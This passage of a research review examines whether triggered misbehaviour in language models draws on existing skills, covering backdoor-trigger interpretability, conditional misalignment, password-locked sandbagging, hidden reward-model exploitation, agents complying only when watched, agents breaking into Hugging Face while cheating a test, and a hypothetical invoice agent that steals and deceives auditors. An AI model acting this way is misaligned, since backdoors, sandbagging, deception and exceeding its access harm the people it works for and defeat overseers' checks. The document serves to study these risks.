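In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to divide the mechanism into finer parts. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that learns to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. A feature might stand for French text or a request to translate.

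Antoun and colleagues looked for features that were active after the trigger but not during ordinary translation requests or ordinary training text. They then tested whether each candidate controlled the language switch. If it did, removing it should keep the output in English despite the trigger, and adding it to a prompt without the trigger should change the output's language.

Many features that detected the trigger almost perfectly had no control over what followed. Halfway through the 8-billion-parameter model, features in the output of the attention heads detected the French trigger without error, but adding them made the model continue at most 2% of clean prompts in French. The features that controlled the language were in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. Adding one of these made the model continue 89% of clean prompts in French. Removing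 a selected group cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%.

Some features near the end of the network only reflected the choice of language. Adding them almost never produced French, and removing them did not stop the trigger from working. The mechanism therefore has separate parts for recognising the trigger, controlling the behaviour and reading out the result.

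With the German trigger, removing features halfway through the network reduced triggered German from 92% to zero, but adding the trigger features there did not make clean prompts continue in German. Antoun and colleagues connect this failure with the small share of German in the training text, which was under 1%. That fits the idea that a trigger is limited by the model's existing skills, although the trigger itself clearly worked well. The attempt may instead have failed because a single feature was too crude to produce German.

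This work supports the earlier finding but does not test it independently, because the same research group studied the same family of models, started from the shared heads and did not measure the overlap again. The most useful new evidence comes from autoencoders trained on text without triggers. They still learned features that switched 91% of clean prompts to French and 93% to German. But when Antoun and colleagues replaced the model's activity with these autoencoders' reconstruction of it, the triggers largely stopped working. Ordinary text was apparently enough to reveal how the model switches languages, but not how the Latin words set off the switch. This is what one would expect if the trigger activates an existing ability through a new mechanism.

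The larger model also had features that responded to both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible. The smallest model had none in 10 layers. So some of the new machinery may serve more than one trigger, at least in larger models. Extending the study to the 24-billion-parameter version failed because the autoencoders did not train reliably.

### Triggers for harmful behaviour

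Lasnier and colleagues say the key open question is whether harmful triggers use existing circuits in the same way or need dedicated ones. Experiments on harmful behaviour give mixed evidence.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues compared models with quite different triggered behaviours. One gave dangerous first-aid advice when the prompt named a particular country, and another refused harmless requests. In an 8-billion-parameter model, they picked five autoencoder features that changed in at least two of three such behaviours and tested them on other behaviours. Suppressing one feature reduced the dangerous advice by 79% and misclassification of reviews by 96%. Amplifying another feature produced the dangerous advice on 78% of prompts without the trigger.

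The features transferred unevenly, with much less effect on a trigger inserted by editing the weights directly, where the best one reduced the behaviour by 42%. Features shared by several triggers may not be part of the model's ordinary skills, since planting a trigger might change the same features each time. But Mahmoud and colleagues used autoencoders trained in advance for each model family, so the features probably describe kinds of activity that the models already had, which is some evidence that triggers use existing machinery.

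The best case for separate machinery comes from Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*. They planted triggers in two 8-billion-parameter models that made them refuse requests, give harmful answers or misclassify news. They then searched for the smallest group of neurons whose removal would stop each behaviour without affecting anything else. In one model, removing 0.42% of the neurons reduced triggered refusals from 100% to nearly zero and lowered the model's score on a school mathematics test only from 72.5% to 72.0%. Even smaller groups were enough for the other triggers, although one model still misclassified 30% of triggered texts from a new source.

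Yu and colleagues conclude that the triggered behaviour sits in a specialised circuit, separate from general ability. Their results show that a planted behaviour is easy to remove, but they are weaker evidence about where the skill behind it is. If the trigger were linked to an ordinary skill, cutting that link would stop the behaviour too and leave the rest of the model working. The search also penalised any overlap between the trigger circuit and the rest of the model, so it favoured finding a separate circuit.

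A further test by Yu and colleagues fits this reading. They looked for the circuit that makes a model refuse harmful requests. After they removed about 3% of one model's attention heads and 0.8% of its neurons, harmful answers rose from 0.8% to 96.9%, while the model kept about 92% of its general ability. The knowledge needed for those answers was already in the model, so a trigger that produced them would only have to suppress the refusal.

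The refusal trigger is also a poor test of competence because its output is a fixed reply. Yu and colleagues could reproduce it in full with under 2% of one model's neurons. An invoice agent that had to answer an auditor would need far more of the network, and it would probably already use much of that in its everyday work.

### One trigger for the reasoning and one for the answer

The language triggers change what a model writes. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) used two triggers to separate a change in a model's hidden reasoning from a change in its answer. The model was GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, adapted to reason in continuous latent thoughts instead of words.

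Ramjee trained it on stories about social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. An arming trigger went with immoral reasoning. A release trigger allowed that reasoning to show in the answer, but did nothing alone. On 1,000 new stories the model answered as follows:

| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Share of training examples | Answers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
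| None | Moral | 40% | 94.2% moral |
| Arming only | Immoral | 20% | 91.7% moral |
| Release only | Moral | 20% | 93.8% moral |
| Both | Immoral | 20% | 87.6% immoral |

The last two rows both include the release trigger and differ only in the arming trigger. Adding the arming trigger turned mostly moral answers into mostly immoral ones. Ramjee infers that the harmful behaviour comes from the hidden state that the arming trigger sets up.

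A probe gave some support for this. Ramjee trained it to tell the model's latent thoughts in the "both" condition from those in the "release only" condition. He then used it to tell "arming only" from no trigger, two conditions in which nearly all the answers are moral. The probe was right 89.4% of the time at the first latent thought, but only 58.3% by the sixth. He interprets this as the model beginning with immoral reasoning and then suppressing it as it settles on a moral answer.

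The probe may simply have picked up a trace of the arming trigger that faded as the model went on, since in both comparisons only one side contains that trigger. The Gaperon experiments showed that detecting a signal is weak evidence that it controls behaviour. The answers don't settle the matter either, because the model could still draw on both triggers directly when it wrote its answer. Copying the latent thoughts from an armed run into an unarmed one would be a better test. If the answer then turned immoral once the release trigger was present, the latent thoughts would be carrying the behaviour. Ramjee leaves interventions to future work.

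The training also created the state that the experiment found. Two fifths of the training examples paired the arming trigger with immoral reasoning, and early in training the model learned that reasoning as written text, which latent thoughts later replaced. So the model had practised being armed while giving a moral answer. The experiment shows that training can produce such a state, but not that one would form in a model whose developers reward only good behaviour.

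The same layers computed the thoughts in all four conditions. The armed and unarmed thoughts occupied different regions of the model's internal space, but this does not show that separate machinery produced them, because one network can be in different states when it does different things.

### Choosing a language and choosing a strategy

On balance, the evidence favours the view that a triggered behaviour uses skills the model already has rather than a separate set, with something new added to recognise the trigger and connect it to those skills. The evidence is strongest for language switching in one family of models and indirect for harmful behaviour. If a triggered theft worked the same way, the agent would rely on the skills it uses every day to deal with banks and auditors.

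But choosing an output language is very different from choosing a strategy. French is a single property of the text, and the right setting stays the same from one word to the next. It also sustains itself, because a model that has written a few French words would ordinarily continue in French. In the theft, however, the same aim might require the agent to pay today, wait tomorrow and lie next week. After the bank's request, most of the text in front of the agent would still point towards honest conduct.

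For a theft, the new part would therefore have to do more than it does for the Latin triggers, because it would have to keep steering the agent's ordinary skills towards the theft as circumstances changed. The Gaperon developers only had to give their models examples of French and German text after the trigger, which didn't involve training anything like that. A fixed signal might be enough if it activated a goal that the agent could then reason about, but none of these experiments required a model to pursue a goal past an obstacle.

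## Does triggered behaviour go beyond what was trained?

The Gaperon models write French or German in response to the Latin triggers because their developers trained them to. A compiled response can explain such behaviour, since the training data contained both the cue and what follows it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a harmful example in which an agent whose system prompt places the user in Reykjavik writes "Magic location detected!" and then carries out a task from a fixed menu.

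Acts that the training data did not contain are harder to explain as a compiled routine. Suppose an attacker trained the invoice agent only to make the false payment after the notice, and the agent then also lied to the auditor. The lie would have to come from something more general than a stored routine for making the payment.

### Misbehaviour that spreads from one topic

Training a language model on one narrow kind of harm can make it behave badly on many other subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested whether mixing harmless examples into the training data prevents it.

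Researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, such as crushed oleander leaves. The other recipes were safe and contained no fish. They then asked the model eight general questions, each in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time to someone who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time to someone choosing historical figures to invite to a seafood dinner. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of these three questions.

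GPT-4.1 separated the two settings less cleanly. It also gave misaligned answers to some ordinary questions, even with only 10% poisoned recipes.

The effect was larger in a second experiment, which mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as Python text. The questions had nothing to do with programming.

| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers with the template | Misaligned answers without it |
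|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 22.3% | Below 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 25.0% | Below 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 31.2% | Below 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 43.3% | Below 2.1% |

The models picked up the sea and the code template as triggers, without anyone planting them, because both resembled the harmful part of the training data. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and when they used bad security advice instead of insecure code.

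Cues that were not in the training data also triggered the behaviour. Several other hints of programming raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to answer personal questions as Adolf Hitler would when given the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Some of the resulting models also claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt an unexpected character. If the invoice agent's trigger generalised in this way, a notice that some other manager had left might also set off the theft.

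Further training weakened the effect but did not remove it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 benign examples. With the code template, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without the template. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The benign examples were ordinary conversations, so they gave the model little direct training in how to answer after the template, yet misaligned answers with the template became far rarer than in the table. The triggered behaviour probably depends on some of the same weights as the model's ordinary behaviour.

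### Worse acts than the training contained

Dubiński and colleagues report that triggered models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived people on subjects unrelated to their training. GPT-4o, for example, had learned to put poison in fish recipes, but those recipes contained no replies to someone bored on a fishing trip. The content of such answers must have come from what the models already knew. The simplest explanation is that training changed a general tendency, which the cue brings out.

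However, a model could follow a general tendency learned in training without any live reasoning. It might have learned something like "after this cue, answer as a villain would", and its training data contains enough about villains for it to do so on any subject. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that the models are not using a stored list of harmful acts, but they leave open whether the models reason towards harmful ends.

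The invoice agent's untrained lie to the auditor would be ambiguous in the same way, because dishonesty might simply have spread from one act to another. Whether the lie would agree with what the agent had told the bank is a separate question.

### Harmful answers and competent action

None of these answers required a model to get anything done. Other models judged each answer's alignment and coherence, but not whether the advice would work. Nobody questioned the model afterwards, and a bad answer to one question did not make the next question harder.

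The models were also inconsistent. Even GPT-4.1 trained on 90% insecure code gave aligned answers more than half the time when the template was present. If the invoice agent chose independently at each of ten steps, with a 43.3% chance of acting against the company, it would do so at all ten only about once in 4,300 attempts, and one honest reply to the auditor could expose the theft. This calculation probably understates the chance of a sustained defection, because an agent that can reread its own false statements may be more likely to continue in the same way. But the experiments used separate questions, so they did not test whether a model would keep to a harmful course.

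There is less evidence about action. Dubiński and colleagues cite a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) of models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Later safety training removed their misbehaviour on tests resembling ordinary chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the models acted as agents. So this kind of misalignment can extend beyond conversation. Dubiński and colleagues' own experiments used only small-scale fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning, the stage where a model would normally learn to act over many steps.

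### Full skill behind a password

Recipes and code templates changed what the models were inclined to do. An earlier line of work used a trigger to change how well a model could do it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to show their full ability only when the prompt contained a password. For each problem *x*, the training data had one of two forms:

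*D* = {(*x*, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + *x* + password, strong answer)}.

The weak answers came from a smaller model. In the programming version, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to write code as badly as a 1-billion-parameter model unless it saw the password.

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. One example cannot teach a model to program, so the skill must have been in the weights already.

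Demonstrations in one subject often unlocked the model's abilities in others, even when each subject had its own password. This fits the view that a trigger can reach abilities the model uses across many tasks, since unlocking one subject should have done little for the rest if each password led to separate skills.

Password-locked models are in some respects a poor guide to a defection that was never practised. Their training data included strong answers to prompts containing the password, so they had practised doing well when it was present, although they could also solve new problems. The password also changed only how well a model did a task, whereas a notice that triggered a theft would change the invoice agent's goal. Greenblatt and colleagues add that a locked model may contain a simple hard-coded condition, while hidden abilities that arose naturally could depend on context in more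 complicated ways.

Later studies have mostly kept to short tasks. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes 48 deliberately underperforming versions of three models, tested on multiple-choice science questions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) comes closer to the invoice agent, because its password-locked models also had to use a command line and Python to find hidden text in a security exercise. This exercise tests whether a model can choose its next action from the result of the last one, but it doesn't include anyone who becomes suspicious and starts asking questions.

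### A trained aim that reached a new case

Misbehaviour can also spread towards a particular goal instead of getting worse in general. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, it learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong in them. They also trained it to hide what it was doing. The model has no trigger, but it is a useful comparison because its many habits all serve the aim of getting a higher score.

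Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave a copy of this model a small add-on that they had trained on other models to make a model describe its own learned behaviours. Across 100 questions, the copy described 16 of the 52 behaviours with the add-on and two without it. The model had generalised to one of the 16 rather than being directly trained to show it.

For example, one of the biases that Marks and colleagues held back for testing was that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word. When *Diff Mining* (2026) examined how training had changed the model's word predictions on Spanish text, colour words stood out.

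A theft would need this more directed kind of extension. If the invoice agent had an aim such as getting the money, it could apply that aim to a bank request it had never seen. A general tendency to behave badly might instead lead it to insult the auditor, which would be misaligned but would not help the theft.

The evidence is still indirect because it consists of an admission and a change in word predictions, not actions. Adding a colour word to a paragraph also takes no planning. Even with the add-on, the model never produced a statement that it was trying to raise its score. Its behaviour could come from a general rule such as "include whatever scorers like", without any calculation about the score.

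### New workplaces and familiar skills

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues rewarded their models only in watched episodes, so whatever the models did when unwatched went beyond their reinforcement learning. They also tested whether the difference between watched and unwatched behaviour carried over to workplaces absent from a model's reinforcement learning.

The study had two settings besides the sales office. In one, the agent had to send questions on sensitive subjects to a weaker model instead of answering them. In the other, it had to skip an automatic check for errors when it saved code for customers on the free plan. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues took models trained in each setting and tested them in the other two. The gap between watched and unwatched compliance appeared in all 24 combinations they tried. The average gap was smallest, at 42 percentage points, for models that moved from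 coding to sales, and largest, at 92 points, for models that moved from sales to the sensitive questions. The gap also remained when the cue changed, such as when a plain sentence in the prompt replaced the monitoring file.

The effect did not extend to a different kind of conflict. In one test, the agent had to summarise a spreadsheet that recommended replacing the agent itself. Before reinforcement learning, the model misrepresented the recommendation in 13% of episodes. Afterwards, it did so in between 4.5% and 11%, so the training that had widened the gap in the workplaces reduced this deception. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues describe the three workplaces as variations on a single conflict between a company's rule and a user's interests.

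The coding job is the best example here of a defection that needs skill. To break the rule, the agent had to repair the errors in a customer's code, which can take many steps. Nobody gave it a special routine for doing this disobediently, and it didn't need one, because the repairs are the same whether or not they break the rule. This supports the idea that an agent can defect using the same skills it uses when it obeys, at least when the defection consists of ordinary work and nobody tries to stop it.

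### Agents that overstepped without a planted trigger

Some of the strongest evidence about execution comes from agents with no planted trigger. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents were sharing ways to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They most often said they were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

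The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has disclosed similar ones.

The Hugging Face case is good evidence that general skill can sustain a long project outside an agent's instructions. The agents worked for days, divided up tasks and revised their methods, which would be hard to explain as a stored sequence. But the defection was very close to their assigned work, which already required finding weaknesses in software. Turning to another company's systems changed their target more than the skills they needed. The invoice agent, by contrast, would have to move from paying bills to deceiving the people who check them.

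Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, so the case provides little evidence of how well they could have deceived an auditor. The agents may also have had some practice at cooperating. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May, and training could have accidentally reinforced some of that cooperation.

The number of agents also helped. If 700 agents each had an independent 1% chance of finding a way in, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time. A lone invoice agent with the same skill would fail 99 times in 100. The real agents shared their discoveries, so their chances were not independent, but the example shows why a large group's success can make each member look more competent than it is.

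Situations can act like triggers even when nobody has planted one. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests ten leading models in 35 scenarios where they could act against an organisation's interests. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 62.1% of runs on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never did. Misbehaviour was close to zero when a scenario contained neither a threat nor an opportunity. The models were apparently responding to a reason and a chance to misbehave, which is more flexible than responding to three Latin words. Outsiders do not know everything the models' training contained, so it is hard to say how far this behaviour went beyond it.

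### Long action against opposition

A triggered theft would combine several conditions that these studies mostly examine separately. The agent would have to start at a cue, do things its training had not covered, keep going over many connected steps, and cope with people trying to find out what it had done.

Experiments with triggered agents usually fix the harmful act in advance. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) follows triggers through multi-step tasks, including a driving task in which each action changes what the agent sees next. In the driving task, the attacker aims for something like a sudden stop. In a web-browsing task, the aim is a wrong purchase that looks like a success. *Kerkoporta* (2026) notes that earlier tests of triggered agents mostly used fairly short tasks with few decision points. It uses long coding tasks instead, but the researchers still trained the harmful behaviour into the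 model.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reviewed a larger danger, in which one message activates hidden instructions in many agents, which then destroy data together. Experiments and real incidents had shown the separate parts of this scenario, but up to 5 August 2026 he found no public case of the full sequence from a dormant condition to widespread destruction. A single agent's theft would require less than that, so the absence of such a case is only weak evidence about the invoice agent.

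No known 2026 study of triggered agents tests sustained action against active opposition after a trigger. The separate results cannot simply be added together, because opposition changes the task as it proceeds. When one method failed for the Hugging Face agents, the software did not start checking them more closely. An auditor who receives a poor answer, by contrast, will ask harder questions, request more documents and perhaps call the bank, so each mistake makes the next step harder.

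## Does the model contain a full misaligned agent before the trigger?

Suppose the invoice agent steals money after the notice and gets past both the bank and the auditor. The day before the notice, it was paying invoices correctly and reasoning only about invoices. It is not obvious what a thief inside the agent would have consisted of then, though it seems natural to say one was there all along.

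### Four models that make the same payment

At least four kinds of model could pay legitimate invoices for months and then make the same false payment. The examiner in the last column can study the agent's network and show a copy of the agent a fake notice.

| Case | What exists before the notice | What happens when the bank asks for a second approval | What an examiner could find |
|---|---|---|---|
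| **Fixed script** | A stored response to the notice, including the account number | The agent resubmits the payment, stops, or refers the request to a manager | A direct link from the notice to the payment, which still works when the money would be useless |
| **Shared competence directed by a stored goal** | The agent's everyday skills, a goal it is not yet pursuing, and a link from the notice to that goal | The agent looks for a way past the request, about as skilfully as it handles honest approvals | A small addition that changes what the agent aims for. Damaging its bookkeeping skills also damages the theft |
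| **Hidden agent with its own machinery** | A goal and separate parts for planning, all idle | The agent looks for a way past the request, with a skill unrelated to its everyday work | Planning parts that do nothing on honest invoices. The theft survives damage to the bookkeeping skills |
| **Schemer that reasons all along** | A goal that the agent consults every day | The agent may have prepared for the request weeks earlier | Reasoning about theft or oversight while the agent handles honest invoices |

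The constant schemer should be the easiest to catch, because an examiner could find evidence of its scheming on any day. But an examiner who read only its written reasoning could miss it. Carlsmith points to initial evidence that models may sometimes do schemer-like reasoning within a forward pass, without writing it down.

Asking the agent about its goals would not settle much either. Roger reports that when people write the opening words of an answer and let the model continue, some Claude models sometimes say that they want to make paperclips or are secretly maximising engagement. He doubts that these answers reveal much about how the models think.

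Most of the disagreement is about cases where a stored goal directs shared competence. In these cases, the goal is inactive before the trigger, as it is in a hidden agent, but the model regularly uses the same planning ability for honest work.

### The argument for a hidden agent

The case for saying that the thief was there all along has four steps:

1. To get past the bank and the auditor, the agent has to choose its actions by what they will lead to. It needs a goal, a model of how the bank and the auditor behave, and an ability to plan.
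2. The notice contains only the news that the finance director has left. Reading it does not change the agent's weights or teach it any skills.
3. The goal, the world model and the planning ability must therefore have been in the weights already.
4. Anything that has all three is an agent, and this one has a misaligned goal.

The argument's first step holds only if something goes wrong, since a script is enough to make a payment that nobody questions. An agent that responds to one email at a time might also need less planning than the argument assumes. Still, if an agent dealt successfully with a series of unexpected obstacles, its success would be hard to explain without some planning towards a goal.

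The world model and the planning ability were in the weights before the trigger, but the agent needed both for its job, and the world-model theorem applies equally to an honest agent. Their presence is not evidence of a misaligned agent, so the argument depends on whether the misaligned goal was also in the weights.

The third step is weaker than it looks, because an agent can pursue a goal after the notice without having stored it before. The notice might supply the goal, as it would if an attacker wrote it and included an instruction to pay a certain account. Or the agent might form the goal when it reads the notice. The models that learned to poison fish recipes seem to have picked up a general tendency to behave badly after certain cues. An invoice agent with such a tendency might steal simply because it handles payments, even though it had no aim of robbing this company before it read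 the notice.

People can also be disposed to acquire a goal without yet having it. A clerk who finds the safe open one evening may take the money without ever having planned to. She may have been easily tempted the day before, but it would be wrong to say that she already intended to rob the safe.

Developers could test which of these is true of the agent by giving a hundred copies the fake notice, each in a different simulated company, and seeing where the money goes. Suppose most of the copies pay the same account, whose twenty-digit number appears in none of the files. A second copy would have a one in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of randomly guessing the first one's number, so the number must have been in the weights. If the copies instead pick different accounts and different ways to do harm, they probably formed their aims after reading the notice.

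A fixed script would store the account number too, so this test is not enough by itself. The developers would also have to find that the copies kept the same destination while adapting their methods to each bank. Together, these two results would be good evidence of a stored goal.

The last step of the argument has a separate problem because it gives no reason to believe in a second planner. The goal, world model and planning ability all belong to the invoice agent, which everyone already knew could plan. At most, the argument shows that this agent has an additional goal that takes effect after the notice.

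### The argument that the phrase explains little

The opposing argument starts from the idea that redirecting a capable model might take very little information. In *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, Roger guesses that ten steps into about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1 was already trying as hard as it could to solve maths problems. The rest of the training taught it which methods work best. He estimates that everything the model learned during reinforcement learning would fit in a few megabytes of example text, and that making it try hard and use the knowledge it already had would take "at most a few KBs".

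Four kilobytes is about 33,000 bits. If each bit took one parameter, as in Carlsmith's toy picture of a goal-achieving engine, they would take up about one thirty-millionth of a trillion-parameter model.

If general skill plus such a small redirection amounts to a hidden agent, every capable model nearly contains an enormous number of them. On Carlsmith's picture, a model is within 50 parameters of pursuing any one of more than a quadrillion goals. An honest invoice agent would nearly contain a thief, a whistleblower and an obsessive stamp collector. Saying that a dishonest agent contained a hidden thief would then do very little to explain how it differs from an honest one.

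These sizes are guesses, and they may be too small for a theft. Roger's estimate of kilobytes is for trying hard at an assigned task, not for waiting months for a notice and then keeping to a secret aim while people ask questions. If a model's skills and values are entangled, as Carlsmith warns they may be, redirecting the model could mean changing a large part of it.

Even if the sizes are right, a small difference can have a large effect. The account number is only a few characters of a payment, but it determines who gets the money. Two agents might differ in only 50 of a trillion parameters, yet after the notice one would keep working and the other would rob the company. Their similarity means only that someone could easily turn the honest agent into a thief.

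So the argument is stronger against the idea that a hidden agent explains the competence of the defection than against the idea that a stored goal matters. The stored goal still explains why the agent turned against the company, but the agent's skill in doing so came from months of honest dealings with banks and auditors. A search of the network for a second planner might therefore find nothing even if the model is dangerous.

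### Goals that are asleep

The agent could have a goal that plays no part in anything it does, just as people keep most of their beliefs and desires while they are asleep. A bookkeeper who has decided to rob her employer on Friday still intends to do it on Thursday night, while she is asleep and not thinking about anything.

Philosophers describe this as a difference between occurrent and dispositional states. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), occurrent states are active at a given time, and a neural network would encode them in its activations, the temporary activity produced by a particular input. Dispositional states are usually inactive but can become active. A stored goal would be dispositional before the notice. An examiner who recorded the agent's activity on a thousand honest invoices might see no sign of the goal, just as a recording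 of the bookkeeper's sleeping brain might not reveal her plan.

The comparison supports the idea that an inactive goal can be real, but the bookkeeper also has a plan. She made it while awake, and almost anything that wakes her will let her recall it. If a colleague mentions on Thursday morning that the safe will be empty on Friday, she will pick another day. Only the notice activates the agent's goal. If the bank announced a new check on payments the week before, the agent would learn about it for its honest work but would not adjust a plan for the theft, because it would not yet be planning one.

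*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that believing something means having a whole set of dispositions that typically go with the belief, and that a being with only some of them is a borderline case. The same idea can apply to desires. Someone who wants money will usually notice chances to get it, try another way if one fails, and lose interest in money that nobody can spend. The agent would do none of these things before the notice but might do all of them after it. On this view, the agent may be a borderline case of something that wants to steal, and there may be no more precise answer.

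*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts representationalist theories of belief, which focus on representations inside the mind, with dispositionalist ones, which define beliefs by how they correspond to behaviour. Applied to goals, the two approaches could give different answers if later training broke the link from the notice to the stored goal. The agent would then ignore the notice, so a dispositionalist would have little reason to say that it still wanted the money. A representationalist might say that the goal was still there but disconnected. This second description would matter to the developers in practice, because further training might restore the link.

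### Predicting a thief

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) offers a way to decide whether something has a goal without examining its internals. To apply his method, the intentional stance, to the invoice agent, a developer would assume that the agent is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively really does have beliefs and desires.

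Dennett considers an obvious objection, that the method works on everything. We could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and our prediction that it will not move would always come true. He replies that the method gives us no new power to predict the lectern, because we already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

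Before the notice, attributing a desire to steal to the agent is much like attributing to the lectern a desire to stay where it is, because it doesn't improve our predictions. We can predict everything the agent does by assuming that it wants its invoices paid correctly. We would predict exactly the same behaviour if we assumed that it wants to rob the company, but only after the finance director leaves, or after some other cue, such as the departure of the head of marketing. Months of honest work are therefore not evidence for one of these secret desires over another, or over having none.

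The desires lead to different predictions only about situations that have not occurred, but Dennett's method can take those situations into account. He imagines Martians who use physics to predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering shares by telephone. If they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, he says, they have missed a real pattern. That pattern consists partly of what would have happened if things had gone differently, so what the agent would do after the notice can be part of a pattern too. Developers can also create the situation for a copy of the agent by showing it a fake notice.

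*AI Wellbeing* explains that interpretationists like Dennett credit a system with beliefs and desires only if doing so explains it better than treating it as a physical system or an artifact. To meet this test, the copy would have to do more than make the payment, because "It pays this account when it sees the notice" already predicts that. This description treats the agent as a device with a built-in response, an approach Dennett calls the design stance. In the theft with ten decision points and five possible replies at each, describing the agent as a device could require fifty separate rules. If one goal, such as getting the money into the account without being stopped, predicted most of those fifty responses, it would be the better explanation.

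The predictions don't need to be exact. Dennett points out that a chess player who takes the intentional stance often can't identify an opponent's next move, but can reduce dozens of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen. Likewise, if we attributed the goal of stealing to the agent, we couldn't predict the wording of its reply to the bank, but we would predict that it will not refer the request to the manager who knows that the company owes nothing.

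Surprises would also help to show which goal the agent has. Dennett discusses a thermostat that turns off a boiler when a room is warm enough. The same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment, so its states are barely about temperature at all. A single payment is just as ambiguous, because it could come from an agent that wants the money, one that wants to damage the company or one that wants to help the account holder. The agent's response to each new situation, such as a frozen account, rules out more of the possible goals. Dennett sees no point at which a thermostat, made gradually more complex, suddenly starts to truly represent the world, so on this approach, having a goal should also be a matter of degree.

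The intentional stance is good for distinguishing a fixed script from the other three cases, but it doesn't show what kind of machinery produces the behaviour. Dennett warns against assuming that a pattern in behaviour must come from a similar pattern in the brain. He thinks some version of that assumption will probably prove correct, because it is hard to see how else a finite brain could deal with so many possible situations. But this is an argument for compact, reusable machinery, which the shared-competence model has as much as the hidden agent does. The experiments on planted triggers are better evidence on this point, and they mostly favour shared machinery.

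### Roger's reasons for doubting that a benign model hides a schemer

So a dormant goal could be real, but training would still have to produce it. Roger gives several reasons why models built like DeepSeek-R1 are unlikely to scheme. These reasons lowered his estimate of the probability of scheming in the first AI systems that can speed up alignment research tenfold. He might have guessed about 25% in 2022, but his post puts it at about 15%, allowing for precautions that developers might take.

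Speed costs are not among these reasons. Roger thinks training has too much slack to remove scheming once it has begun. He proposes starting a model's written reasoning with a short passage of scheming, then giving the model as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero had, with a mild penalty for length. He puts a 75% probability on the scheming surviving. If he is right, Carlsmith's speed estimate does little to rule out constant schemers and gives less reason to expect triggered ones instead.

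Roger argues that a language model's reasoning stays fairly close to human reasoning because reinforcement learning adds so little to what the model learned by predicting text. In that text, characters who work very hard on maths and programming problems are hardly ever secret schemers. In a related 2026 comment, he says he thinks developers who train a model on examples of the AI they want are much more likely to get roughly that AI than some other character pretending to be it.

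This argument may be less reassuring about the invoice agent. Stories and news reports contain many trusted bookkeepers who turn out to be embezzlers, so a character who works honestly until the right moment is less strange than a mathematician with a secret plan for world domination. Roger also expects future AI systems to be much less anchored to human text, and he sees perhaps a 20% chance that they become much more misaligned than the people controlling them.

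Roger's other main reason is that the same weights produce both a model's quick answers and its long reasoning. Developers could train a model to have a kind personality when it answers at once and a malicious one when it thinks at length, but he expects the two to be similar unless there is strong pressure to separate them. To test this, he suggests training one group of models to scheme when they reason, and another to do the same while staying nice when they answer directly. He gives an 80% probability that the second group would need at least 1.5 times as many training examples, after allowing for the examples needed to learn to answer directly.

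If quick and slow behaviour usually go together, good quick behaviour is evidence of good slow reasoning. Suppose a share *q* of the models that training might produce are malicious when they reason at length, and a share *r* of those models still look good in everything the developers have observed. If the other models always look good, the chance that a good-looking model is malicious is

*qr* / (*qr* + 1 − *q*).

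If *q* and *r* are both 10%, the chance falls from 10% to about 1.1%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much reassurance Roger's correlation could provide.

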